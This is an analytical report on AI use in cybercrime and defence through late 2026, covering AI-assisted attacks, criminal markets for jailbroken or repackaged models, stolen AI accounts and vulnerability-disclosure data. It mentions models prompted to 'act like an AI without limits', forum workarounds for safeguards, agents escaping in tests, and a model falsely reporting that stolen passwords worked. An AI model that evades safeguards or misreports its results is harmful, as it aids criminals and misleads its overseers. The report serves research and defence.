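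None of the attacks in the table is a confirmed case of hacking for hire. This is weaker evidence against it than it seems, because investigators rarely see who paid, as Reuters found with the clients of the Indian firms. Somebody may have commissioned one of the attacks without leaving any trace on the attacker's computer.

The choice of victims is more informative. The PaperCut attacker evidently started with a flaw and attacked whoever was exposed to it, as an access broker would. A client with a lawsuit or a grudge would have no reason to target 395 organisations that happen to run the same printing software.

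The espionage campaign is the closest case to hacking for hire because people chose the targets before the attack. People also approved the important steps, yet most of the attacks failed. Models have improved greatly since then, so one success in ten is probably too low an estimate for a similar group today. But no later public case gives a success rate for targets chosen in advance.

### How investigators recognise AI

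Investigators can rarely watch an attacker at work, so they infer the use of AI from what is left behind. The most direct evidence is an AI company's record of the attacker's requests and the model's replies, as in Anthropic's two cases. Even with this record, the company may not be able to tell whether a reported break-in really happened, because the model's replies can be false. Claude, for example, reported that passwords worked when they did not. An attacker can avoid leaving such a record by running an open-weight model privately.

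An attacker's own files can also be good evidence that AI did much of the work. Blackpoint's folder contained dated records of the project from its first day, which would be hard to explain unless an agent did the work. But such finds depend on attackers making mistakes. Those who leave a server open to the internet are probably less careful than other attackers, so the public cases may understate what skilled groups can do with AI.

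Code style is less reliable evidence of AI's role. Ordinary programmers now use AI to write code, and a criminal might ask a model to tidy up an exploit that a person had written. An attacker could also add typical AI comments to mislead investigators, or remove them to hide the model's role. An invented severity score is better evidence than neat formatting because people seldom make that mistake, but it shows at most that AI wrote some of the text.

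Speed can also mislead investigators. Hundreds of actions a minute are too many for a person to type, but a conventional program could produce them as well as an AI agent. A better sign of an agent is a change of plan that depends on what the attacker found, such as a new approach after an unusual error. Even then, an investigator needs to rule out a person working alongside the software.

Investigators may overcount AI-driven attacks by mistaking conventional automation for AI, or undercount them by missing an agent that ran privately and left no distinctive traces. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, says it is now reasonable to assume that every attacker uses AI "in some capacity". That is plausible, but "in some capacity" includes asking a chatbot to translate an email, so his statement is not an estimate of how many attacks agents carry out.

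### What the companies gain from these reports

Google announced its November findings in *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), which also promotes a Google product for defending against AI attacks. GreyNoise and Blackpoint sell security services. Customers of all three companies may buy more if they think attacks have changed completely.

A report that Anthropic's model helped spies is embarrassing for the company and could invite regulation, but it also advertises the model's abilities and shows the company catching misuse. Such cases also support Anthropic's long-standing argument that advanced AI is dangerous.

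These interests are a reason to judge the observations separately from the headlines. One pilot system and several campaigns that people supervised are limited evidence for an "era of autonomous attacks." The observations are harder to dismiss, because the companies also published findings that were less likely to alarm their customers. Google published its September finding that it had seen no fully autonomous attacks, and GreyNoise reported that the PaperCut attacker took over only 12 networks.

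There have been fewer independent investigations than the press coverage suggests. Dozens of articles about PaperCut can all rest on GreyNoise's figures. Blackpoint's evidence is more useful because it came from the attacker's files, and it agrees with GreyNoise's on when the work began and how quickly it progressed. No similar second investigation has confirmed Google's account of exploit_agent, the most autonomous case in the table.

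### The Binance theft

Attackers' AI played a much smaller part in the largest theft of the period. In late October 2026, hackers took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). According to Binance's own investigation, the hackers prepared for months, during which they used fake job interviews and hijacked an AI tool.

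That tool belonged to Binance. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that the tool was the only new feature of the attack and that the other steps needed no AI. The hackers may still have used AI to make some of those steps easier, such as preparing for the interviews or writing messages, but skilled people could have carried them out years earlier.

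The amount stolen was nearly eight times the estimated $813 million that ransomware victims paid in 2024. The thieves spent months on one chosen company, whereas the PaperCut attacker started with an empty folder and had hundreds of victims within days. A client who wants one particular target hacked needs someone with the Binance thieves' patience and skill at deception, and none of the agents in the six cases has shown both.

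## What criminal markets sell, and how fast they are changing

People who sell to strangers have to advertise, so if AI agents were turning break-ins into a commodity, there should be signs of it in the forums, messaging channels and online markets where criminals trade.

### What would count as evidence

The table lists five kinds of evidence, roughly from the weakest to the strongest.

| Evidence | What it can prove | How it can mislead |
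|---|---|---|
| Advertisements | Somebody expects a product to attract buyers | The product may not work, or may not exist |
| Forum talk | People are interested, and some describe their results | Members repeat news stories, and those who succeed may keep quiet |
| Sales | People pay for the product | They may get nothing useful from it |
| Use in attacks | The product works for at least one criminal | Investigators see only some attacks and often can't identify the tool |
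| Victims' losses | The crime does more harm | Losses rise and fall for many reasons besides AI |

Most of what researchers have published about these markets comes from advertisements and forum talk.

### AI on open crime forums

The most thorough study of forum talk is *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, which Jack Hughes, Ben Collier and Daniel Thomas published in March 2026 and later updated. The title names two possible futures. In a "stand-alone complex", a criminal buys a packaged system of AI agents that does the work of a whole gang. In "vibercrime", criminals use AI to help write code, but their businesses stay much the same.

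The researchers searched an archive of more than 100 million posts from crime forums and chat channels for words such as "GPT" and "Claude". They kept the 97,895 threads that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and December 2025. From these they chose 3,203 to analyse closely: 300 at random, 300 spread across topics that a program had identified, and 2,603 that a language model had marked as relevant to AI-assisted coding. One of the researchers also read more than 20,000 others. The random threads were essential because the language model had picked out long discussions of AI coding that were rare on the forums as a whole.

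Hughes and colleagues found a lot of curiosity about AI but little change in how people hacked. AI mostly helped members who could already program, by saving them time looking up error messages or copying code from websites. Beginners got more out of ready-made scripts, which the forums had offered for years. The researchers found no credible account of anyone using AI to find a new flaw, and no market for AI services that would run attacks or launder the proceeds.

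AI made more difference to schemes that earn little from each victim or web page. Members used it to fill websites with text that would attract advertising money, to run fake social media accounts and to write to the targets of romance scams. Some schemes brought in only a few hundred dollars a week, and members complained that too many others were doing the same thing.

The University of Edinburgh, where Collier works, announced in May that the study had passed peer review, and quoted Collier telling industry "don't panic yet". By then the data were five months old, and much stronger models had come out. The researchers later added discussions up to 10 July 2026, bringing the total to 175,290 threads, and analysed a further sample of 575.

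By then, criminals had widely adopted Claude for programming, but mainly for tasks common to any software business. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get useful results. Members also reported falling prices for freelance programming, and some announced that they had finished an AI-built project but later complained that they couldn't make money from it. This kind of price competition fits the commodity argument, but it affected ordinary code. The researchers again found no evidence of major disruption to the hacking side of the business.

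The study covers forums that anyone can join, so it reveals little about closed groups. Hughes and colleagues answer that if AI were making a real difference, somebody would be selling tools or guides on the open forums. That argument is weaker for AI than for earlier technologies, because a criminal with a good general-purpose agent may not need to buy anything from other criminals. Flashpoint, a security company, reports that individual criminals increasingly run automated tools on their own machines and rely less on underground networks for specialised services.

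The researchers' own data also show why a lack of talk about AI hacking is hard to interpret. Talk about using AI to write articles peaked early and then declined, which they take as a sign that the methods had begun to work. People could likewise be hacking with AI without talking about it. But the article writers shared their early successes before they went quiet, and the researchers found no similar success stories about hacking. Their reading is therefore the better one for the period they studied, which ended before the PaperCut attacks.

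### Counts by security companies

Security companies describe a much faster change. Halcyon, which sells ransomware protection, examined 4,000 entries from 77 Telegram channels, 20 forums and five markets. Muncaster (2026), in *Infosecurity Europe*, reports that posts mentioning AI tools rose from 38 in December 2025 to 1,486 in February 2026.

That is a 39-fold increase in two months, but it counts posts, not products or buyers. Halcyon also found that sellers advertise the same tool through several channels, so they can keep selling if one closes, and use automated Telegram accounts to handle sales. A few busy sellers could therefore produce many posts. Two months of figures are also too few to distinguish a lasting trend from a burst of advertising.

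Halcyon counted 1,988 attacks publicly claimed by ransomware groups in the second quarter of 2026, 5.7% fewer than in the first (Lagonsin, 2026, *Ransomware attacks speed up as hackers use AI tools*). It also found that attackers were using AI more widely and moving through networks faster. AI may therefore have changed how the groups worked without yet increasing the number of victims they claimed.

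Other counts differ too much to be measuring the same thing. SiliconANGLE's *Criminals have moved AI out of testing and into daily use* (2026) reports that Flashpoint found mentions of criminal AI toolkits in more than 22 million posts in the first half of the year. That averages about 3.7 million a month, roughly 2,500 times Halcyon's figure for February. Repeated advertising probably explains part of the difference, since Flashpoint describes heavy spamming on the messaging services where sellers offer criminal AI.

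Bitsight's count is more useful because it compares AI with other topics. The company followed thousands of posts on 16 forums from February to August 2026 and found that discussion of AI grew by 45%, while mentions of ransomware fell by 49% and mentions of phishing by 8.5% (Pogorelec, 2026, *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans*). Busier forums alone therefore don't explain the growth in discussion of AI. Police action and moves to private channels probably account for some of the fall in ransomware mentions, so the figure doesn't mean that half of ransomware disappeared.

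Bitsight also found a seller on a restricted forum offering an autonomous hacking tool. The tool works through a list of targets from the buyer and runs on stolen access to commercial AI models, so somebody else pays for the computing. The seller claimed 1,072 findings on 199 machines. Bitsight could not verify that number, and even if it is right, it doesn't measure how many machines the tool broke into. Bitsight argues that the tool would be effective even if only a small share of its findings were accurate, which may be true for a criminal who will accept any victim.

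Trellix's *Weaponized AI* (2026) surveys advertisements from the first half of the year. The products include a chatbot without safeguards for $8 a month, software that disguises malware, and a tool that supposedly turns a company's web address into a complete plan of attack. Trellix calls the threat "not speculative" and says that criminals are actively using these services, but it repeatedly concedes that it can't verify what the services do. Its best evidence of real trade is a public review of the disguising software and a dispute over its customer support, which indicate that at least one person had probably bought it.

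One seller in the survey, advertising a $100-a-month AI tool, warned customers that it would work "for you, not instead of you", and that serious jobs still took skill. Sellers usually gain by promising more, so this admission is more believable than most of the claims around it.

Other companies agree that sellers now offer more finished products. The Russian security company Red Security found that advertisements for ready-made AI services had tripled in a year, to 34% of posts about AI attacks and fraud, according to CNews' *Red Security* (2026). Sellers had previously offered mostly separate prompts and instructions. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest* (2026) reports that criminals can now buy access to attack platforms with the AI built in. Hughes and colleagues found no such market on the forums they studied, but one does exist elsewhere in the underground, though nobody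 has shown how many customers these platforms have.

### Ordinary models sold as hacking tools

The Russian company Positive Technologies and ITMO University studied services that charge between $60 and $700 for access to supposedly specialised hacking AI. Antipov (2026), in *Хакеры тоже попались на развод*, reports that they examined the leaked code of one service and found that it ran an ordinary open-weight model from the French company Mistral, with instructions to act like an AI without limits. The model's answers drew on public articles about security. The seller had advertised that the service could scan networks and create viruses that change their own form, but it could do neither.

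More than 4,000 people had registered, but only about 200 had paid. Ordinary subscriptions to criminal AI services cost $20 to $50 a month, according to CNews' *Начинающим злоумышленникам продают обычные нейросети под видом хакерского ПО* (2026). At $50 each, 200 subscribers would bring in $10,000 a month, which is a good income for one fraudster but little evidence of a large industry.

Sellers in this market have long repackaged existing AI systems. Hughes and colleagues cite research from 2023 which found that 212 criminal AI services relied on only eight underlying systems. People who said they had developed one much-publicised criminal chatbot later described it as just an unrestricted ChatGPT. CSO Online's *AI tools becoming hot commodities on ransomware marketplaces* (2026) reports that several operators now use the best-known brand name, and that some of them take the money and deliver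 nothing.

Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) also describes many products as public models repackaged and sold at inflated prices. It warns against dismissing all of them, because some do remove restrictions and the most elaborate systems cost thousands of dollars. A repackaged model can be useful if the underlying model is good. The leaked service used a weak one, but a seller could repackage GLM 5.3 and advertise it the same way. The frauds are therefore good evidence that buyers can't trust sellers, but we can't infer much from them about what criminals could do with the best open-weight models.

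### Everyday use and reported losses

Rapid7 found that criminals use AI mainly to speed up routine work, such as drafting phishing messages, researching targets, fixing code, translating conversations with victims and sorting stolen files. Fully autonomous hacking systems are possible, but Rapid7 wrote in June that attackers "are not embracing them as expected". Cases that became public from July to November make that statement look outdated, though there are still few of them.

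Among 55 documented cases of AI use in attacks, the Positive Technologies study found five in which models acted autonomously or nearly so. Those five included legal searches for flaws and tests in which agents escaped, so fewer than five were autonomous criminal attacks. Researchers can only collect cases that somebody has detected and published, so this count doesn't show what share of all attacks are autonomous.

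*All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) reports that the FBI received more than 22,000 complaints about fraud involving AI in 2025, with reported losses of over $893 million, or about $40,000 per complaint. These losses come from fraud, where AI may have supplied a false voice or a convincing message, so they don't measure AI break-ins. Ransomware income also grew by 39% between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026, according to a Rapid7 estimate reported by CSO Online. Nobody has worked out how much of that increase, if any, came from AI.

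### Stolen and resold AI accounts

Stolen and jailbroken AI services make up most of what Halcyon found for sale, and they are the cheapest items. A stolen ChatGPT account can cost as little as ten cents. Trellix found a buyer offering between 50 cents and $35 for stolen access to a Claude account, depending on the subscription type and remaining allowance. This trade is much closer to a commodity market than the trade in AI hacking tools, because the product is standard and buyers can compare prices.

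A stolen account gives a criminal access to a strong commercial model at somebody else's expense. It also makes the criminal harder to identify, because the AI company's records show the account's real owner. But the access is unreliable, because the owner may notice the bill or the company may close the account during an attack.

Rapid7 points out that stealing an AI account may give a thief confidential documents as well as computing power, because employees upload contracts, customer records and source code to AI services.

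Resellers also offer access to models for less than the developers charge. Pogorelec describes a reseller that advertised an open-weight GLM model at about a twentieth of the official price for reading text. Some of these offers are probably fake. Hughes and colleagues noticed a clear increase in 2026 in scams that pretend to resell access to Claude.

### What slows criminals down

Many criminals have little reason to change because their current methods work. One ransomware group made an estimated $193 million between July 2025 and March 2026, according to Rapid7 figures in CSO Online. Beginners can get ready-made scripts for free. Better AI models would change this only if criminals could earn noticeably more with them than with their current methods.

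Distrust between criminals holds back sales in particular. A cheated buyer can't go to the police, and even an honest seller may fail to protect customers. Pogorelec reports that somebody broke into one well-known criminal chatbot service this year and exposed the email addresses and payment data of roughly 19,000 users. Better models won't make sellers more honest, but they may let capable criminals do without sellers.

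AI agents also make mistakes and are easy to notice. Members of the forums that Hughes and colleagues studied were reluctant to use AI-built attacks without long testing, and they needed enough knowledge to see what had gone wrong. Better models would probably help most with reliability. Legitimate businesses also want agents that make fewer mistakes, so criminals will benefit from that progress without paying for it. Stealth may improve more slowly because few legitimate customers need an agent that hides from security staff.

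Safeguards also make commercial models harder for criminals to use. From late 2024, forum members found that ways around them were scarce and often stopped working within a week. Hughes and colleagues think this limits large-scale use, though it can't stop a determined person. Strong open-weight models remove that limit for anyone able to run them. Bitsight saw mentions of such models rise sharply while mentions of branded criminal chatbots fell by 8.7%.

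Criminals who hack for money also have to collect and launder it. Sundriyal and colleagues analysed 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from nine fraud communities on a darknet forum, up to January 2026. Members often discussed AI in the communities for hacking knowledge, stolen card data and fraud techniques, but hardly mentioned it in those for forged documents, bank accounts and money laundering. The latter communities are much smaller, and the laundering one had only 1,626 posts, so the lack of discussion there is less certain than the study's overall size suggests. But it fits older evidence that laundering depends more on people and bank accounts than on software.

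The same study found that 71.6% of users took part in only one stage of fraud. Anyone selling a complete automated service would have to combine skills that now belong to different people. AI might help with some of this, for example by faking video to pass the checks banks use when someone opens an account. Halcyon found a tool whose seller claimed a 92% success rate against identity checks, though this figure also comes from an advertisement. Better models would make such fakes more convincing, but somebody would still have to take the risk of collecting the money.

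Police action disrupts these markets without ending them. Radware's *From Hackers to Founders* (2026) notes that many forums return after a takedown with a new address and better security. Customers who move to another forum face new risks. ZeroFox's *The Underground Economist* (2026) describes a forum that absorbed many users of a rival after police reportedly seized it. A hacking group then leaked the new forum's database, exposing the internet addresses of 44,300 users. Better AI models would do little to reduce the risk of arrest for these markets' users.

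### Whether anyone sells AI hacking for hire

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public evidence that any hack-for-hire firm has used AI agents to break into targets for its clients, or that any seller has both offered and delivered such break-ins as an automated service.

The products closest to automated hacking for hire still leave much of the work to the buyer. The tool that Bitsight found takes a list of targets, but the buyer has to supply the stolen AI access and turn any findings into something valuable. The planning tool in Trellix's survey is supposed to produce instructions for attacking a named company, but the buyer has to carry them out. Someone who wants to read a former partner's email would still need to hire a hacker.

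Sophos' *AI in the underground* reports that offers to hire or partner with people who can use AI for crime have increased since January 2026. Recruiters who used to look for programmers and con artists now also advertise for prompt engineers, who specialise in getting good results from AI models. This demand suggests that using AI well for crime is still a skill that others will pay for.

The lack of evidence is less informative about established hack-for-hire firms. They find clients through recommendations, so they don't need to advertise on forums or mention that software wrote their emails. Language models can help write phishing messages, and it would be surprising if no firm had tried one. Proof would probably have to come from a prosecution, leaked company records or an AI company's account of customers it had banned.

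A cheap hacking service for the general public would need to advertise, because it could not rely on recommendations alone. Researchers have been watching many of the places where it would look for customers, and so far they have mostly found stolen accounts, repackaged chatbots and tools that nobody has independently tested. These findings are more informative about cheap public services than about services sold through recommendations.

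## What has changed for defenders, and what has not

Criminals who build or rent hacking agents still need systems they can break into. Software owners reduce the number of vulnerable systems when they fix flaws, and users reduce it further when they install the fixes. A flaw is worth much less to an attacker if both act quickly.

### Why speed matters

Suppose the library program's volunteers release a patch that four thousand libraries need. Lbath and colleagues cite older research in which silent automatic updates fixed half of the vulnerable machines in 27 days, compared with 41 days for manual updates. If libraries kept updating at those rates, about 400 would still be vulnerable after 90 days with silent updates, and about 870 with manual ones. The real numbers would probably be higher, because the owners who remain tend to update more slowly.

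An attacker who can build an exploit in an afternoon therefore finds nearly all the targets still open, while one who needs three months has missed most of them. Faster exploit writing makes each day of delay riskier, and many organisations are slow to fix flaws. According to Verizon figures in the same review, organisations had fully fixed only 26% of known exploited flaws in 2025.

### More flaws, including old and severe ones

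Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 CVE records published from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The monthly total rose from 4,302 in January to 16,949 in October. A new record often describes an old mistake, so the increase doesn't mean that software suddenly became worse.

AI probably caused much of the increase, but nobody knows how much. Only 2,290 of the records from 2026 name an AI system as the finder, and most name no tool. Other causes contributed, including growth at VulnCheck, one of six organisations that issued two thirds of the additional records. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) explains that VulnCheck had deliberately expanded its work issuing records.

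A better sign of AI's influence is who published the records of flaws. The number that software makers and projects published for their own products grew by a factor of 2.8, compared with at most 1.3 in any year from 2019 to 2025. The number from outside parties, such as researchers and bug bounty programmes, grew by a factor of only 1.6. The owners of code therefore seem to have gained most from AI searches so far.

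The share of records rated critical or high in severity rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% in July–October 2026. The share was already rising before the strongest models appeared. With the mix of issuing organisations held constant, it rose from 38% in 2023 to 42% in 2024. Records that credit an AI system were about as likely to be rated critical or high as other records from the same organisations.

Severe flaws at least ten years old surfaced 6 to 11 times as often per month as in 2025. Most of that increase reflected a rise in flaw records overall, though old flaws also became a larger share of the total. The age of a flaw is known for most records about the Linux kernel but for only 2% to 3% of the rest, so this finding covers a small part of the world's software.

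More people are finding flaws too. The records credited 10,326 distinct finders in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 3,987 a year earlier. First-time finders received 70% of the credits, up from 51% in 2025. Until 2026, that share had fallen every year since 2022. But only 43% of the 2026 records name a finder.

### Firms with early access to Mythos Preview

In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) tried to isolate the effect of one model, Mythos Preview. The study compares 13 firms that had early access to it with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms bar from using its models. Disclosures by the two groups had followed similar trends before the 13 firms got access. Repeating the comparison with a launch date one year earlier showed no effect.

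After the launch, the firms with access disclosed about 120% more flaws relative to the Chinese firms, or roughly 36 more per firm each month. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose about two and a half times. The number of flaws that an average firm credited its own staff with finding rose from about 4 a month to 32, which is the most direct evidence that the model helped.

The increase itself is more certain than the 120% figure, which depends on the comparison group. Compared with 26 large firms outside China, the increase was only about 40%, though that comparison stops in May, before disclosures peaked. Chinese firms are also smaller and follow different disclosure rules.

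After the 13 firms got the model, outside researchers, who didn't have it, appear to have moved to other targets. Those who had worked only on the 13 firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it and roughly 2.5 times as many in other companies' software. Part of the drop may continue an earlier decline. If the shift is real, companies without access get some of the benefit, but they also have more reports to deal with.

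### How long a fix takes

The time from report to fix has hardly changed. The Zero Day Initiative buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors, who have 120 days to fix them. In a sample of 1,417 of its advisories, Lbath and colleagues found that the yearly median time to a fix stayed between 96 and 119 days from 2016 to 2026. The median for the latest quarter was 148 days, but that quarter included only 28 fixed cases.

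Google's Chrome team has become slightly faster at fixing flaws reported by outsiders. The median time to fix them was 50 days from 2020 to 2023 and 36 to 45 days in 2026. Flaws whose reports credited an AI system took 16 to 26 days. Those reports may have been clearer or come with better proof, or the flaws may have been easier to fix.

Mosk also found no slowdown at the firms with early access, and the estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. But these measures cover only flaws that somebody has fixed and published. Glasswing partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws in the programme's first weeks, while Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month. These companies could have a long queue of flaws waiting to be fixed or published without it affecting any public figure.

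### Are attackers getting faster?

Mandiant measures the average time from a patch's release to the first known attack on the flaw. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives 63 days for 2018, -1 day for 2024 and an estimated -7 days for 2025, with negative numbers meaning that the attack came before the patch. In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) concludes that attackers now routinely exploit flaws before a patch exists.

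VulnCheck's figures look much flatter. Its *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) reports that attackers were already using 23.6% of newly exploited flaws in 2024, and 29.0% in 2025, by the day the CVE record appeared. Garrity found that the share was 23.4% in the first half of 2026. Attackers exploited about 200 of the flaws published in that half-year within 31 days, a similar number to earlier years.

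Both companies can be right, because a few very early attacks can make an average negative. Suppose attackers first exploit four flaws 3, 5, 10 and 20 days after the patch, and a fifth 73 days before it. The average is -7 days, but the median is 5 days and four of the five attacks came after the patch. The companies also measure from different events, Mandiant from the patch and VulnCheck from the CVE record.

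Mandiant's figure is poor evidence about AI. The average time to exploit had already dropped to 5 days by 2023, before language models were finding flaws in real software. *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024) reports that 97 of the 138 exploited flaws Mandiant analysed that year were zero-days. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counted 90 zero-days in 2025, within the yearly range of 60 to 100 that Google had seen over the previous four years. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches resulted directly from AI.

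Other sources report far steeper falls. Flashpoint's *N-Day Vulnerability Trends* puts the average time from disclosure to attack at 745 days in 2020 and 44 days in 2025. A chart in *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) shows the average time until a public exploit appears falling from 2.3 years for flaws published in 2018 to about three hours for those published in 2026.

Such charts exaggerate the change if they group flaws by year of publication. The data in *Certifying Ghosts* end on 1 July 2026, so attackers had at most six months to exploit a flaw published that January, but more than seven years to exploit one from 2018. Flaws from 2026 that attackers first use in 2028 will raise the average for that year of publication. Flashpoint's series may have the same problem, depending on how the company assigns flaws to years.

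Lbath and colleagues avoid this problem by giving every flaw the same 90 days. They use CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws.

| Source | Start of the clock | End of the clock | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Patch | First known attack | Average of 63 days in 2018, -7 in 2025 |
| Flashpoint | Disclosure | First observed attack | Average of 745 days in 2020, 44 in 2025 |
| Garrity | CVE record | Entry in VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws | Median of 120 days in 2025, 80 in early 2026 |
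| Lbath and colleagues | CVE record | Entry in CISA's catalogue, if within 90 days | Median of 2 to 5 days every year from 2022 to 2026 |

The last row is the fairest comparison between years, but its 2026 figure covers only records published up to mid-July, so it excludes the PaperCut and PHP2Shell attacks and everything after the weights of GLM 5.3 came out. Google's count of 22 zero-day exploits in August could be an early sign of change.

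Garrity's median fell from 120 to 80 days. The number of very early attacks barely changed, so most of the fall must come from flaws that attackers first used after more than a month. Attackers may be exploiting those flaws sooner.

### Are attackers using more flaws?

The number of exploited flaws has grown much more slowly than the number of published ones. Garrity counted 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, 10% more than in the previous six months, while CVE records grew by 45%. Of 1,061 flaws credited to AI-assisted searches, attackers had used 14, or 1.3%. That is close to the rate for all flaws, so attackers do not seem especially drawn to the ones AI finds.

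Rapid7 (2026), which counts only flaws of high or critical severity, reports a steeper rise in exploited flaws, from 71 in 2024 to 146 in 2025. This rise came before the jump in disclosures in 2026.

At the firms with early access to Mythos Preview, the share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%. The share fell because the firms published many additional flaws that attackers were not using. Mosk found no change in the number of exploited flaws compared with large firms outside China. The counts are small, so this result rules out a doubling but not a moderate rise or fall.

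### Reports that nobody has fixed

Large companies can assign staff when many reports arrive at once, but maintainers outside these companies often can't. The share of reports they fix varies widely between programmes. The table uses figures that Lbath and colleagues collected.

| How the reports reach the owner | Programme | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic testing built into the project's own work | OSS-Fuzz | 71% within 90 days |
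| Selected reports | Google's Project Zero, 2019 to 2021 | 93% |
| Selected reports | Google's Big Sleep | 94% |
| Selected reports | FuzzingBrain | 58% |
| Bulk reports | syzbot, a fuzzer for the Linux kernel | 26% within 90 days |
| Bulk reports | Patch the Planet, run by the company Trail of Bits | 24% |
| Bulk reports | Anthropic, after review by a security firm | 25% |
| Bulk reports | Anthropic, sent without outside review | 5% |
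| Bulk reports | XBOW | 12% |

Sending fewer reports would not necessarily raise the share that maintainers fix, because the programmes also differ in their targets and in the severity, accuracy and age of their reports. Reports were also going unfixed before AI began producing them. From 2019 to 2023, three quarters of syzbot's reports remained open after 90 days.

Anthropic's backlog of reported flaws with no known patch grew from 1,499 on 22 May to 4,458 on 2 November. On the first date, according to company figures preserved by Openwall (2026), Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches. By the second, it had reported 5,087 and knew of 629 patches. In between, it sent about 21 reports a day, while maintainers fixed about three. Some of the reports are recent, some may be wrong, and Anthropic may not know about every patch, but the gap is too large for these reasons to explain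 all of it.

In May, Anthropic said that human checking limited how many of its findings it could report. Its published policy is to suggest fixes where possible and to send reports at a pace maintainers can handle (Anthropic). The November figures suggest that the pace was still too fast for many projects.

### What AI does for defenders

AI helps most when the people who receive its findings can also change the code. Three vendors that scanned their own software shipped many times more fixes than before. One of them, Mozilla, shipped 271 fixes in a single Firefox release. These vendors avoided the delay of persuading an outsider to read a report. Their fix counts don't show how many flaws remain.

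AI can also write fixes for software flaws. A Google agent and an OpenAI system have contributed patches that maintainers or customers kept. Linux kernel maintainers accepted every fix submitted by PortGPT, an agent that adapts existing patches to older versions of software. Adapting a patch is easier than designing a new one, but it could help the many users who run old versions. Patch the Planet, which has people review AI-written fixes, got 69% of its patches accepted.

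A patch can stop the demonstrated attack but leave the underlying mistake, or introduce a new one. In the library program, a careless fix might block one form of the request for a neighbour's loans but allow another. On one benchmark, a language model without an agent's tools introduced new vulnerabilities while trying to repair software. Checking patches is therefore as important as writing them, but it is the task with the least published evidence.

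Lbath and colleagues graded the evidence for 15 defences, ten of which are in the table. They graded evidence as strong only if a source other than a vendor had confirmed a security benefit in large-scale use.

| Defence | Evidence | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Programming languages that prevent memory errors | Strong | These errors fell from 76% of flaws in the Android platform in 2019 to below 20% in 2025 |
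| Removing code that attackers can reach | Moderate | Tailoring an operating system's kernel to its use removed 50% to 85% of the exposed code |
| Scanning one's own code with AI | Moderate | Three vendors shipped many times more fixes |
| AI patches with human review | Moderate | Maintainers accepted 69% of one programme's patches |
| Automatic updates | Moderate | Half of vulnerable machines were safe in 27 days instead of 41 |
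| Separating parts of a program | Moderate | Reports of one kind of Chrome flaw fell from 9 to 2 in six months |
| Mathematical proofs written with AI | Weak | One company proved parts of 123 software libraries free of crashes, for inputs of limited size |
| Automatic checking of patches | Weak | An AI judge agreed with a careful human reader on 85% of fixes |
| AI that detects intrusions | Weak | A vendor reported that 80% of its alerts were correct over 120 days |
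| Giving each account as little access as possible | Weak | Nobody has published a measured result |

A weak grade means the evidence is thin, not that the defence fails. Limiting each account's access is standard advice, and it would help against an agent that moves through a network with stolen passwords. AI detection has more specific problems. In one test, an AI system missed at least 40% of the alerts from real attacks. In another, researchers misled a model by placing text in the records it was reading.

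None of the research behind these grades tested a defence against an attacker who uses AI. Memory-safe languages should work equally well against people and agents, because they prevent the memory errors that both would exploit. Defences that rely on slowing an attacker down may work less well against an agent that can keep trying cheaply.

AI may also make some older defenses easier, such as removing code that attackers could exploit. Anthropic used Claude on OpenSSH, a widely used remote-login program, to remove a fifth of the code that a stranger can reach before logging in.

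### Whether the flaws will run out

Some practitioners expect the surge of disclosures to end once AI has searched the existing code. Others think defenders will never catch up by fixing flaws one at a time. In 2014, the security writer Bruce Schneier framed the question as whether vulnerabilities are sparse or plentiful.

Fixing a given number of flaws hinders attackers less when a program has more of them. Suppose the owner of a program fixes 80 flaws, and an attacker independently finds one of the original flaws at random. If the program started with 100 flaws, there is an 80% chance that the owner has already fixed the one the attacker found. If it started with 10,000, the chance is less than 1%.

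One earlier study found no clear sign that mature software was running out of flaws, while another found a decline in flaws in the operating system OpenBSD after years of careful auditing. The number of records was still rising in October 2026, and old, severe flaws kept appearing, so Lbath and colleagues see no sign so far that flaws are running out. This is only weak evidence that they never will, because an expanding search can find more flaws each month even if it will eventually run out of them.

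The supply of flaws also changes over time. Programmers add new mistakes with new code, and a stronger model can find flaws that an earlier one missed. A project might run out of flaws that today's models can find, then face more after the next release. Memory-safe languages prevent one large class of flaws, but mainly in new code. Language models have so far translated only programs of a few thousand lines from C, an older language without that protection, into a safer one.

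### When several people find the same flaw

Three parties reported the same PHP flaw within six weeks, and Linux maintainers see many duplicate discoveries. VulnCheck also describes an OpenSSL flaw that the company AISLE had found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it. Such overlap would be rare if flaws were extremely plentiful and people searched at random.

These collisions are consistent with flaws being sparse, but AI searches are not random, so the easy flaws could be running out while many harder ones remain.

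Collisions, in which two parties independently find the same flaw, are a problem for coordinated disclosure whichever side is right. If there is a 5% chance each week that somebody else finds a flaw, the chance that somebody does is about 20% over 30 days and about 48% over a 90-day disclosure period. If that person is an attacker, secrecy mainly keeps users from protecting themselves.

Shorter disclosure deadlines reduce this risk but leave less time for repair. The typical flaw reported through the Zero Day Initiative takes more than three months to fix, so a strict 30-day deadline would often mean publishing the details before a patch existed. Vendors may be pacing their work to the deadline, in which case a shorter one would make some of them faster, but a volunteer project with hundreds of unread reports has less room to speed up.

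Linux treats AI-found bugs as public because others have probably found them too. This lets more people help with the fix, but it also gives less capable attackers information they might not have found themselves. The rule works best for projects with many active developers.

### Two readings of the records

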